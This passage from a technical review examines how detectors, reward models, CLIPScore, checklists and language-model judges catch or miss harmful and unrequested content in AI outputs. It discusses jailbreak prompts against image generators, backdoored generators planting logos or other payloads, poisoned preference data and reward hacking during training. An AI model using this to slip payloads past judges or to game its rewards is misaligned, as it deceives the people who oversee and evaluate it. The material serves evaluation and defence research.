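This test is easier than real moderation. Its word list contains only words that the same toxicity detector already rated as very offensive, so it mainly measures whether the software can read them. It gives no false positive rate. It also doesn't help with the lake example, because "Safe for skating" would pass any toxicity detector. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which means a disease on a hospital sign but can be a sexual remark beside people of a particular ethnicity.

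*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial filter that extracts an image's text, lists the objects in the scene and gives both to a language model to judge together. The paper compares the filter with two models that process the image directly, using 44 images whose safety depended mainly on their words. The false positives below are calculated from the precision the paper reports.

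| Detector | Harmful images caught, of 25 | Harmless images flagged, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 8 |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 | 14 |

KidsNanny flagged all of the harmful images, but also 42 percent of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 84 percent of the harmful images and 74 percent of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it had flagged under 6 percent of each, which distinguished them no better. ShieldGemma 2's developers say that harm arising from text and scene together is outside its scope.

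The company tested its own product on very few images, all from a benchmark category for sexual content. Some of its other figures can't be right. On a larger subset of images with text, the recall reported for ShieldGemma 2 implies 93 missed harmful images, but its recall on the full set, which includes that subset, implies only 44. The results for the 44 images are at least consistent with each other.

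### Judging the whole picture

A model that sees the finished image can in principle both read the sign and see the ice. In Jin and colleagues' test of general harm, GPT-4o caught 86.4 percent of harmful images and flagged 2.9 percent of harmless ones. When it saw only prompts, it caught 90.8 percent of harmful prompts but flagged 54.8 percent of harmless ones. The two test sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that seeing the image prevents many false alarms.

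GPT-4o was much worse at detecting harm that comes from text and scene combined. In the human check by Liu and colleagues, it identified 72.9 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged about 24 percent of the safe ones. If 1 image in 100 were harmful, only about 1 in 34 flags would be correct at these rates, compared with about 1 in 4 at its rates for general harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on 53.9 percent of the images, close to chance. Both models date from 2024, and their successors may well do better.

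Two separate filters used together still don't assess a combination as a whole. Zhang and colleagues combined a prompt filter with an image filter and caught 92.1 percent of the harmful object pairs, but their figures imply that the combined filter also flagged about 35 percent of harmless images. The prompt filter alone caught 83.1 percent of the harmful pairs, with the same false positive rate. The image filters alone flagged hardly any harmless images, but the best of them caught only 52.9 percent of the harmful ones.

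Training a classifier on such pairs helps most with pairs it has already seen. The multi-headed classifier's recall rose from 21 to 91 percent on familiar pairs, but only to 68 percent on new ones. Its F1 score on the new pairs implies that about half of its flags were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often generators produce these images. They count a success only if the same image shows both objects and is unsafe, so their figures are joint success rates.

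| Generator | Both objects appear | Both appear and the image is unsafe | Mean CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 41.5% | 0.254 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61.2% | 55.2% | 0.273 |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.274 |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 84.1% | 0.305 |

The older generators seem safer mainly because they often leave out one of the objects, just as those in the 2024 benchmark often failed to write the words. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1 have nearly the same CLIP similarity, although their joint rates are 43 points apart. FLUX.1's joint rate is probably too high, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already worked on it. They did not select prompts this way for GPT-image-2, which still produced a harmful combination 84 percent of the time.

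### Measuring harm and usefulness separately

A defence can fail by letting harm through or by ruining harmless pictures, and CLIPScore is useful only for detecting the second failure. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against prompts that sound harmless but lead to nude or violent images. It deals with scenes rather than written text, but its tests show why one score isn't enough to evaluate a defence.

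AEGIS works on attention heads, small parts of the generator that control which information shapes the picture. About a tenth of them account for nearly 70 percent of the influence that the researchers trace to unsafe content. While the picture forms, AEGIS compares the output v of each of these heads with a, its output for a reference description of the forbidden content. It then pushes v away from a:

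v_new = v − α × ω × ‖v‖ × â

ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, â is the direction of a, and α sets the strength of the push. The factor ω is 0 when the head's output doesn't resemble the forbidden content and rises to 1 as the cosine approaches the threshold β. A harmless picture should therefore change very little.

The researchers measured usefulness with CLIPScore on 1,000 ordinary captions. To measure harm, they ran a nudity detector or a violence classifier on images from the attack prompts. These are some of the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the cosine multiplied by 100:

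| Defence | CLIPScore, ordinary captions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.85 | 98% |
| ESD-u | 30.58 | 80% |
| ConceptPrune | 30.63 | 11% |
| AEGIS | 30.21 | 3% |
| AEGIS applied to random heads | 22.12 | 0% |

ESD-u and ConceptPrune have almost the same CLIPScore, but attacks succeed seven times as often against ESD-u. Interfering with random heads (last row) stops every attack, but it does so by breaking the generator, which is visible only in the usefulness scores.

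On the newer FLUX.1, AEGIS cut the attack success rate from 85 to 40 percent, while CLIPScore rose from 30.56 to 30.80. The harm figures also depend on the detector. Huang and colleagues measured violence with the multi-headed classifier, which missed nearly half of the harmful images in *JailbreakDiffBench*. The classifier may detect violence better than other kinds of harm, but AEGIS's reported rate of zero for violence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still be too low.

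AEGIS also needs a reference description of each forbidden thing. That is practical for nudity or blood, but it would be hard to write one that covers the sign on the ice and every other harmful pairing of words and scene.

Because the two scores come from different prompts, they don't show how often an attacked image is both harmful and faithful. Jin and colleagues test for both on the same image, counting an attack as successful only if it gets past the prompt and image filters and produces a harmful image that matches the original forbidden request. One attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 57 percent of its prompts past both filters, but only 8.25 percent met all the conditions, so counting every image that got past the filters would have overstated the attack's success about sevenfold.

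## Image metrics and reward models tested on content the prompt did not call for

*ACES* tests translation metrics on added phrases. The closest test for image metrics is OverReal, which Huang and colleagues introduce in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*. OverReal covers things that a prompt mentions but that shouldn't appear in the image. For example, "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" calls for a picture of a coach, but one generator also put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner.

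OverReal involves no attacker. The generators add the tiger themselves, and the prompt contains the word "tiger", whereas prompts don't usually mention an attack's payload. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about attacks. Still, the tiger on the emblem looks a lot like a planted logo, and a user could easily overlook either.

### Mentioned but not wanted

The 698 prompts cover four situations. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among eight generators, and the last column gives the average rate on prompts from real users.

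| Situation | Prompts | Example | Images with the unwanted thing | Real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 200 | a bathroom with no horse in it | 2–64% | 60% |
| Someone's thoughts | 75 | a woman imagining her dead friend arriving by train | 53–89% | 51% |
| Comparison | 237 | a coach as fierce as a tiger | 32–62% | 28% |
| Hidden from view | 186 | a closed cookie jar with gingerbread men inside | 69–95% | 80% |

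Across all prompts, the rate ranged from 41 percent for Ideogram v3 to 73 percent for Qwen-Image. The other commercial systems were GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana, and the other open ones were FLUX.1-dev, OmniGen2 and two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The thing can appear without making the image faulty. For example, the dead friend may appear in a thought bubble, but not on the platform.

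These rates are higher than most users would see. The negation prompts came from templates, but people wrote the others and kept only those on which a Gemini model had failed at least once in three attempts. The researchers chose the 397 real prompts by wording alone, which avoids this selection bias, but a human check suggests that the automatic labels overstate the rates on those prompts by 2 to 12 percentage points. Only about 2 percent of real prompts involve any of the four situations.

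Little of this is coincidence, because when Huang and colleagues replaced the unwanted thing in the prompt with a blank, it appeared in at most 9 percent of images for any combination of generator and situation.

The study also measured attention, the weight each word received while the picture formed, in three of the open generators. Something that was only mentioned in the prompt got 83 to 90 percent of the attention it got when it was requested. Words such as "no" and "like", which should have kept it out of the picture, got less attention than ordinary words.

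Telling the generator to leave something out doesn't always help. When a sentence in the prompt said that the thing should not appear, GPT-Image drew it for 14 percent of the "thoughts" prompts, down from 89 percent. For the five open generators, the rate barely changed on those prompts (86 to 85 percent) and rose from 54 to 66 percent on the comparison prompts. A user who suspects a planted logo and writes "no logos" could make the logo more likely to appear with an open model, although nobody has tested this on a backdoored one.

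### How five graders scored the images

Huang and colleagues sorted the images into four outcomes. In the two faulty outcomes, the unwanted thing either disrupts the picture, as when the coach has a tiger's head, or appears unobtrusively, like the tiger on the emblem. In the two correct outcomes, it is left out or shown in a way that the prompt allows. Claude Opus 5 labeled the images by answering a series of yes/no questions. It agreed with people on whether an image was faulty almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.70 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

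Five graders then scored a sample of the images. CLIPScore and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 are reward models, both versions of CLIP trained further on human preferences. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), PickScore was trained on the choices of people who typed prompts into a web app and picked the image they preferred. HPSv2 was trained on annotators' rankings of images, in which quality took precedence over the match to the prompt. The fifth grader was Claude Opus 5 again, this time rating the match out of 10.

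Each cell below gives two mean scores, first for images that correctly left out the content the prompt did not call for, then for images which that content disrupted. A good grader would score the first group higher.

| Grader | Negation | Thoughts | Comparison | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| VQAScore | 0.85 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.74 |
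| PickScore | 22.9 / 22.9 | 21.3 / 21.8 | 21.2 / 22.0 | 21.9 / 22.5 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8 / 3.0 | 6.6 / 6.4 | 6.8 / 4.8 | 4.5 / 3.6 |

CLIPScore averaged 0.60 to 0.67 for the correct images and 0.69 to 0.74 for the disrupted ones. In raw cosine similarity, the disrupted images scored 0.024 to 0.036 higher. The patch in the BlackMirror tests lowered the cosine by only 0.0003, so an addition mentioned in the text changed it about a hundred times as much, and raised it when it should have fallen.

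VQAScore handled negation well but gave higher scores to the faulty images when the thing was in someone's thoughts or hidden from view. Claude did better in three of the four situations, but it hardly distinguished the images on the thoughts prompts, giving 6.6 to those that left the thing out, 6.4 to disrupted ones and 6.7 to silent ones. Its results may also be inflated, because the same model had labelled the images. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave broadly similar ratings, but the paper doesn't break these down by outcome.

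Averages can mislead here because the images in each group come from different prompts. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of images that the same open generator made from the same prompt, one faulty and one correct. This table shows how often each grader scored the faulty image higher.

| Grader | All pairs | Disruptive | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 64% | 69% | 44% |
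| PickScore | 66% | 72% | 44% |
| HPSv2 | 65% | 69% | 50% |
| VQAScore | 33% | 25% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12% | 6% | 50% |

Overall, CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 chose the correct image less often than chance, though the error rate varied by situation. CLIPScore favoured the faulty image in 75 percent of the negation pairs but in only 38 percent of the pairs with something hidden.

None of the five reliably detected the silent cases, which are the ones most like a payload. Even Claude, which judged about 94 percent of the disruptive pairs correctly, did no better than chance on the silent ones. But the paper's counts imply only about 86 pairs, about 18 of them silent, so a result of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

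The toy calculation for backdoors assumed that the payload had nothing to do with the prompt, so adding it could only lower the cosine. If the payload is related to the prompt, the sum changes. Let k be the cosine between the prompt and the added component, and keep the other sizes as before:

new cosine = (0.32 + 0.3k) / √1.09

With k = 0, the score is 0.307, as before. At k = 0.05, the addition barely changes the score, and at k = 0.15 it raises the score to 0.35. Even a slight connection to the prompt is therefore enough for an addition to raise the score. A payload that illustrated a word in the prompt might also raise it.

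### Selecting and training with these scores

Selecting the highest-scoring of several images would only slightly increase the share of faulty images in OverReal. The paper's counts imply about 594 pairs of images from open generators, and 64 percent of the images were faulty. Keeping the image with the higher CLIPScore from each pair would raise that to about 66 percent. A perfect grader would lower it only to 57 percent, because a generator that makes this mistake once usually repeats it on the second attempt.

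Training can do more damage because it repeats the choice many times and changes the generator each time. In a common method called GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes an image more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so 0.300, 0.300, 0.302 and 0.302 give the same advantages (−1, −1, 1 and 1) as 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) argues that this step makes training go wrong when the scores in a group are nearly equal. With HPSv2 as the reward, scores kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated and their quality collapsed around step 160.

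If a reward model consistently scores pictures with the tiger even slightly higher, a generator trained with it could therefore learn to draw more tigers. This is a prediction, since Huang and colleagues didn't train any generators. But other researchers have found that training or optimizing with these rewards adds things nobody asked for.

An image generator starts from random noise. Abdel Magid and colleagues left the generator unchanged and adjusted this noise to raise the reward for a fixed prompt, such as one for a woman holding a phone. Optimizing for PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier considered at least mildly sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, although the prompts didn't ask for sexual content. Such images from the example prompt could still pass a check for a woman and a phone.

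Another experiment started from pictures of people of different races, with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" that didn't specify race. After optimization for HPS, a classifier labelled the person White in 89 percent of the pictures that had originally shown a non-White person. With CLIP similarity as the reward, the figure was 36 percent. The classifier used CLIP embeddings, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between the two rewards is large.

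People's visual preferences may be part of the explanation. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that PickScore and two later versions of HPS give higher scores to more attractive faces, whatever the caption. A rater who chooses the prettier of two pictures cannot separately record that it also contains something the prompt did not call for. An attacker can also exploit this dependence on preferences. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), poisoned preference data made reward models give higher scores for a chosen concept that barely affected the scores of clean models.

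The reward models are also weak at judging what is in a picture. PickScore and HPSv2 score close to the 50 percent expected from guessing on several of the visual tests in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026). In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) gave HPS 202 pairs of images. One image in each pair had visible defects, such as a distorted object or an extra limb, and the other had none. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53 percent.

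Hong and colleagues then trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS. Its HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but two measures of how well its images matched the prompt fell. On a separate benchmark, the HPS-trained model scored 0.296 for consistency with the prompt, up from 0.242 before training. Whether training on HPS weakens the match between image and prompt therefore depends on what the test measures, and perhaps on when training stops.

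### Repairing omissions

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the much larger FLUX.2 on PickScore alone. On 1,000 prompts, a Gemini model preferred the trained model's images to the original's only 46.1 percent of the time. The images also followed their prompts less closely as training went on. The researchers attribute this to the use of a single score, which lets the generator raise its reward by making images more beautiful even while leaving out more of what the user wanted.

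Their first remedy is a checklist of yes/no questions written from the prompt, a method they take from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). Some questions depend on others, so if the picture has no keys, the question of whether the keys are part of a pattern also counts as failed. Each training prompt has about 18 questions, and the reward is the share that a model answers with "yes". Adding this reward to PickScore raised the win rate from 46.1 to 57.7 percent. The checklist alone did worse, with a win rate of 36.6 percent, because the pictures lost detail.

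Yousaf and colleagues show why such questions are useful for evaluation. In their tests, a safety method called DES, which changes a generator's text encoder so that the generator stops producing nudity, lowered TIFA more than CLIPScore. FID, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, improved from 17.2 to 16.2. The TIFA score fell by a relative 6.2 percent overall, and on questions about food it fell from 84.1 to 71.1. The paper calls the food result a 13.0 percent drop, but it is a drop of 13.0 percentage points, or about 15 percent in relative terms.

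The safety training seems to cause the problem by squeezing the prompts' embeddings together, which gives the generator more similar inputs for prompts with different meanings. Yousaf and colleagues measured the embeddings' spread as their average squared distance from the mean. Under DES, the spread was 80 percent of the original overall and 68 percent for food. Training that preserved the spread and kept similar prompts close together raised TIFA back to 75.4, close to the original generator's 76.3. Attacks still succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for DES and 67.6 percent for the unprotected model.

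CLIPScore is more informative in Yousaf and colleagues' results than they suggest when they call its seemingly unchanged value an "illusion of high utility". It fell from 26.5 to 25.5, a relative drop of 3.8 percent, which is more than half of TIFA's 6.2 percent. CLIPScore never gets near zero in practice. In the BlackMirror tests, a fixed image that ignored the prompt still scored the equivalent of about 20, so a one-point fall covers a good part of the usable range. CLIPScore and TIFA also rank the ten models in the paper's main comparison in the same order, apart from one tie in CLIPScore.

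CLIPScore therefore detects omissions on average, as its results on captions with a wrong noun would suggest. It is much less useful for identifying what went wrong or judging whether a particular image is correct. In one of the paper's examples, it scores an image with the wrong number of vases above the correct one. TIFA's questions can identify the miscounted vases and show that food was affected more than most other categories.

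### Why the checklist still misses additions

A checklist written from the prompt corrects the failure to detect omissions because each missing item lowers the score. An image that lacks one of 18 requested items scores 17/18, or 94 percent. Adding content that the prompt did not request still doesn't lower the score, so the score remains the lower bound that Kasaei and Rohban describe.

Adding more questions about what a prompt requests still doesn't test for content it didn't call for. *Arena-T2I Hard* uses about 30 questions per prompt, which should catch more omissions, but the instructions for Ban and colleagues' checklist forbid questions about anything the prompt doesn't mention or imply, such as an unexpected logo.

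OverReal's prompts raise a further difficulty because they mention the tiger. If the checklist writer includes "Is there a tiger?" as a requirement, the correct picture loses a point and the one with the tiger on the banner gets full marks. A more careful writer could ask whether the tiger is absent. Huang and colleagues didn't test TIFA, so it isn't clear how often its questions would have this problem.

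Using the checklist as a reward can encourage the generator to add unrequested objects. In one example from Ban and colleagues, the prompt asks for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained with PickScore-style preferences and the checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that extra objects make the required ones easier for the grader to recognize. Their evidence comes from inspecting images, and the paper doesn't count how many unrequested objects each model adds.

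Their second remedy is another checklist, which a language model writes for each prompt. It includes a general question about whether the image is free of prominent things that the prompt didn't request. The table shows how often two reward models scored the trained generator's images higher than the original's. One is PickScore, and the other is the researchers' own model, trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena website, where people compare images from different generators.

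| Training reward | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge | Arena model, Gemini judge | Arena model, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 46.1% | 51.7% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| With checklist for requested things | 57.7% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| With check for additions as well | 58.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% | 56.1% |

The check for additions helped in every column, but by 0.4 points in two of them and by 5.3 and 7.4 in the others. The two judges also disagree about which reward model benefited. (The paper's text credits this version with gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points, but those figures match a later model that averages the weights of two training runs.)

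The check applies only to prompts that a language model classifies as strict, such as a request for a logo with no background. For a prompt like "cat in red moccasins", the generator has to invent most of the picture, and penalizing the invented content makes the result worse. Applying the check to every prompt lowered the Gemini win rate from 58.1 to 52.0 percent with PickScore and from 64.2 to 60.5 percent with the Arena model. It also turned the background of one picture flat white.

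Only 31 percent of the training prompts counted as strict, and a payload added in response to any other prompt would not be checked for. Even on a strict prompt, a small logo might pass because the general question is about prominent objects. Like any count of additions, the question also doesn't distinguish a harmless vase from a hateful banner.

Ban and colleagues dealt with one kind of addition more directly. They examined 205 failures and found that the trained generator sometimes wrote meaningless text on objects such as napkins. They therefore added a detector that cancels any positive preference reward for an image with garbled text, but gives no bonus for an image without it. With the Arena model, this approach reached a Gemini win rate of 63.5 percent, compared with 52.6 percent when passing the detector earned extra reward. They argue that a bonus gives the generator a new target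 to exploit.

A payload detector could plausibly work as a veto in the same way. But the researchers knew to look for garbled text only because they had seen it in the failures. A person can also recognize garbled text as a fault without knowing about an attacker, which isn't true of a well-drawn logo or a red tie.

### Images altered to raise CLIPScore

All of these images came from generators that were following a prompt or optimizing a reward. Someone who controls the finished image can also alter its pixels to raise CLIPScore directly. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this while keeping the pictures visually clear, and raised the score by 27.3 percent on average in tests with ImageNet photographs. If an image comes from an untrusted source, a high CLIPScore is therefore poor evidence even that it shows what the text describes.

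They also found that converting the altered images to grayscale lowered their CLIPScore by 63.2 percent on average, compared with 8.5 percent for the originals. They built a simple detector that flags an image when the score drops far enough, both in absolute terms and relative to the score before conversion. It reached 91 percent accuracy, although they seem to have tuned the thresholds on the same images. They concede that it's hard to know whether the detector would work against other methods, particularly ones that raise the score only slightly.

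The grayscale check is meant to detect tampering with the score, so it would probably miss an ordinary payload. For example, a logo that a backdoored generator draws on a backpack is a normal part of the picture, so there is no reason to expect the score to collapse when the image is converted to grayscale.

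## Language-model judges that see only part of the task

Developers often grade text with a language model, usually called a judge, instead of a metric such as ROUGE, which counts shared words and can't recognize harmful content. A judge may detect harmful payloads that such metrics miss, but how well it does so depends on its instructions and the text it receives.

### How developers set up a judge

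A basic judge receives the user's request and the answer. Some judges also receive a reference, which is a correct answer to compare against, or the documents that the answer should be based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) points out that standard templates have no place for the system's instructions and policies, or for the tools it called.

The judge also needs a rubric. *TrustJudge* (2025) prompts its judge to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions better, and to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Nothing in that list concerns harm or unrequested content, and the judge could count an added paragraph as extra detail.

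Developers may use the resulting score to rank models on a leaderboard, select the best of several answers or reward a model during training. Some systems also send the judge's criticisms back to the original model and have it revise its answer.

A judge can miss a payload because it lacks the material that would reveal it, such as the source article for a summary. Providing that material helps in this case, but not when the judge detects the payload and still leaves the score unchanged.

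### Evidence that the judge doesn't receive

Suppose an attack changes something in an output that the judge never sees. The judge then gets the same input for the clean output and the attacked one, so on average it must flag both equally often. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measures this with

Δ = P(flag, given a faulty output) − P(flag, given its correct counterpart)

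If the judge's input is identical in both cases, Δ is 0, however capable the judge is. A judge that flags everything also scores 0.

Ghafouri tested six judges on runs by AI agents that work with medical records. The test set had 193 correct runs and 416 copies with one fault each, such as a dose ten times too high or an order placed without the laboratory check it requires. The table shows results for faults that leave the agent's final answer unchanged, when the judge was told to examine each step.

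| What the judge saw | Δ | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 39% |
| The actions and what the records returned | 0.81 | 7% |

The judges that saw only the final answer still flagged more than half of the correct runs, so their warnings did not indicate whether a run had these faults.

Kumar and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ordinary text from seven public datasets, giving the same judge the same prompt with and without the material that the answer was supposed to respect. The errors are ordinary mistakes, not planted attacks. But the same problem arises when an attacker adds a false statement to a summary, because a judge without the article can't detect from a fluent summary that the article doesn't contain the statement.

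In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its sources didn't give the cost. In three runs, a judge that saw only this answer found no error. When the judge also received the three source passages, it identified a price per square foot in one of them.

Kumar and colleagues tested language-model judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but using the stronger model did not make up for withholding the document.

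The false positive rate on these claims fell from 43 to 15 percent. This drop and the balanced accuracies imply that the share of unsupported claims caught rose from roughly 58 to 72 percent. On news summaries, giving the judge the article cut the share of correct sentences it flagged from 80 to 31 percent, but the share of wrong sentences it flagged also fell, from 93 to 84 percent.

RAGTruth is a collection of answers in which annotators marked each error. Giving the judge the source raised detection of these errors from 65 to 91 percent when a small language model decided whether a complaint matched a marked error. When any overlapping quotation counted as a match, detection instead fell from 95 to 92 percent. The second method overstates detection by a blind judge (one without the source), because a judge whose complaints cover nearly everything will quote most errors by accident. No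 person checked the matches.

### How much of the source is enough

The judge may need only a small part of the source. Given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11 percent of the text, it found 90.8 percent of the errors, compared with 92.7 percent when given the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the researchers' preset target. These detection rates depend on the more lenient way of matching complaints to errors.

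Which material a judge sees matters more than how much it sees. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered detection by at most 5 percentage points. But when the judge received another question's source instead, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it received no source.

A reference can also mislead the judge. On the news summaries, adding a human-written summary beside the article raised the false positive rate from 31 to 70 percent. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge apparently treated these as errors. Counting additions to images has a similar problem, since most additions are harmless. The reference helped in a test on questions with only one correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.65 with neither the source material nor the reference, 0.85 with the source material, and 0.92 with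 only the reference.

### Revising on a blind judge's advice

Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of acting on the judge's criticisms. Models revised their own answers once, and automatic checks scored the results without a judge. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct.

| Feedback | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
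| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the missing material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect feedback from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The blind judge's advice made the system perform worse on instructions and questions. Performance on arithmetic also fell, but that could be chance. On instructions, revisions that followed the advice fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 that the answers had already met. Revisions made with no advice beyond "revise" fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller test with three rounds, the blind judge's advice lowered the share of requirements met from 85 percent to 73, then 71, then 68 percent.

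The set-up behind the result for instructions was unusually harsh, because the blind judge saw only the response and not the instruction. In a more realistic follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. The judge's advice still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, while telling the system to revise raised it by about 6. On questions, the judge lacked only the source material, as a deployed judge might. Its advice did about as much damage there as telling the system to revise, so revision itself could explain most of the loss.

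Judges that saw the material did not always give good advice. With Gemini as the judge, the gain on questions was within the margin of error, and arithmetic results got slightly worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, advice based on the material improved the three results by 7, 16 and 6 points, while advice given without seeing it again lowered all three.

None of these answers contained a planted payload. If one did, a blind judge would probably flag other things, so revising the answer could damage what the user asked for and leave the payload in place.

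### Additions that a judge excuses

Some additions are visible in the answer itself. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges lower their scores for such faults. They had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then alter its answers in 22 ways. People checked the altered answers and kept those that deserved a lower score. The researchers also collected 516 harmless rewordings, which should not lose marks.

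Two kinds of alteration resemble a payload. One adds a relevant but false fact to a good answer (68 cases), and the other makes the answer do more than the user explicitly asked for (50 cases). The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, penalized each.

| How the judge worked | False fact added | More than the user asked | Harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 35% | 68% | 17% |
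| Score and explanation | 43% | 62% | 29% |
| Score on one named quality, such as following instructions | 25% | 80% | 4% |
| Same, with a rubric | 22% | 78% | 3% |
| Choice between the original and altered answers, with rules | 63% | 70% | 28% |
| Score against the original answer | 97% | 56% | 37% |

In the last row, an answer counts as penalized if it got anything below full marks. By this measure, the judge almost always penalized false facts, but it also penalized more than a third of the harmless rewordings. Naming the quality to judge helped the judge penalize unrequested content but made it more lenient towards false facts. The rubrics used a scale from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to mark down a long answer for one bad sentence. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

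The researchers then used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the explanations that came with unchanged scores mentioned an error. They did in 12 of the 19 cases where the judge didn't penalize an answer for doing more than the user asked, but in only 4 of the 38 cases with added false facts. The judge therefore seems to have overlooked most of the false facts but noticed most of the unrequested content and excused it.

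These are small numbers from one judge, and the count included any error an explanation mentioned. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which an explanation counts only if it identifies the planted error.

Newer judges also score too leniently after identifying a fault. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had wrongly passed a run as safe. In nine, the judge's explanation acknowledged that the agent's reported value contradicted the medical record. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge identified the key error in two students' solutions but still scored them too high.

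*QEDBENCH* (2026) provides a closer parallel, in which the output follows the request but is false. One request asked for a proof of a false statement, and some models made up algebra to produce one. Nearly every leading judge scored these proofs 0.9 out of 1, apparently giving more weight to whether they did what the user asked than to whether the mathematics was correct.

### False statements and current judges

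*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges. For each of 275 questions, the researchers changed one fact in the source passages and had the three models answer from the altered version. The judges then checked the answers against the original passages for any factual error. The judges caught between 78 and 91 percent of the answers that had adopted the false fact, depending on which model answered and which judged.

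The result most relevant to a payload comes from 45 answers that gave both the true value and the false one. The judges flagged these answers 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for answers that gave only the false value. The sample is small (the 95 percent interval for the first figure is 55 to 79 percent), but the difference suggests that judges are more likely to miss or excuse a false statement when a correct one is nearby.

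A person reviewed 25 of the judge's flags on answers that had avoided the planted error and found no clear false alarm. In 22 cases, the judge had flagged a different, real mistake. With a sample this small, the true share of false alarms among such flags could still be as high as 12 percent.

These detection rates are far above the 22 to 43 percent that GPT-4-Turbo reached in 2024 when it scored answers on their own. But the newer judges had the sources and were asked directly about errors. GPT-4-Turbo also did well on false facts when it could compare against the original answer, so the set-up may explain much of the improvement. Small models can still be very poor judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B read pairs of responses, one that satisfied a rubric and one that violated it, and judged both correctly in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs.

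### Reward models for text

A reward model for text gives each answer a single number and no explanation. Its developers show it pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust it until the one that people preferred scores higher. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, give the standard loss for a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

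Here r is the reward, and σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. The loss uses which answer was preferred, but not the reason for the preference. To learn to penalize a harmful sentence in a helpful answer, the model needs pairs in which such a sentence determined the preference. If most pairs contrast a dangerous answer with a refusal, the model could learn to reward refusals instead.

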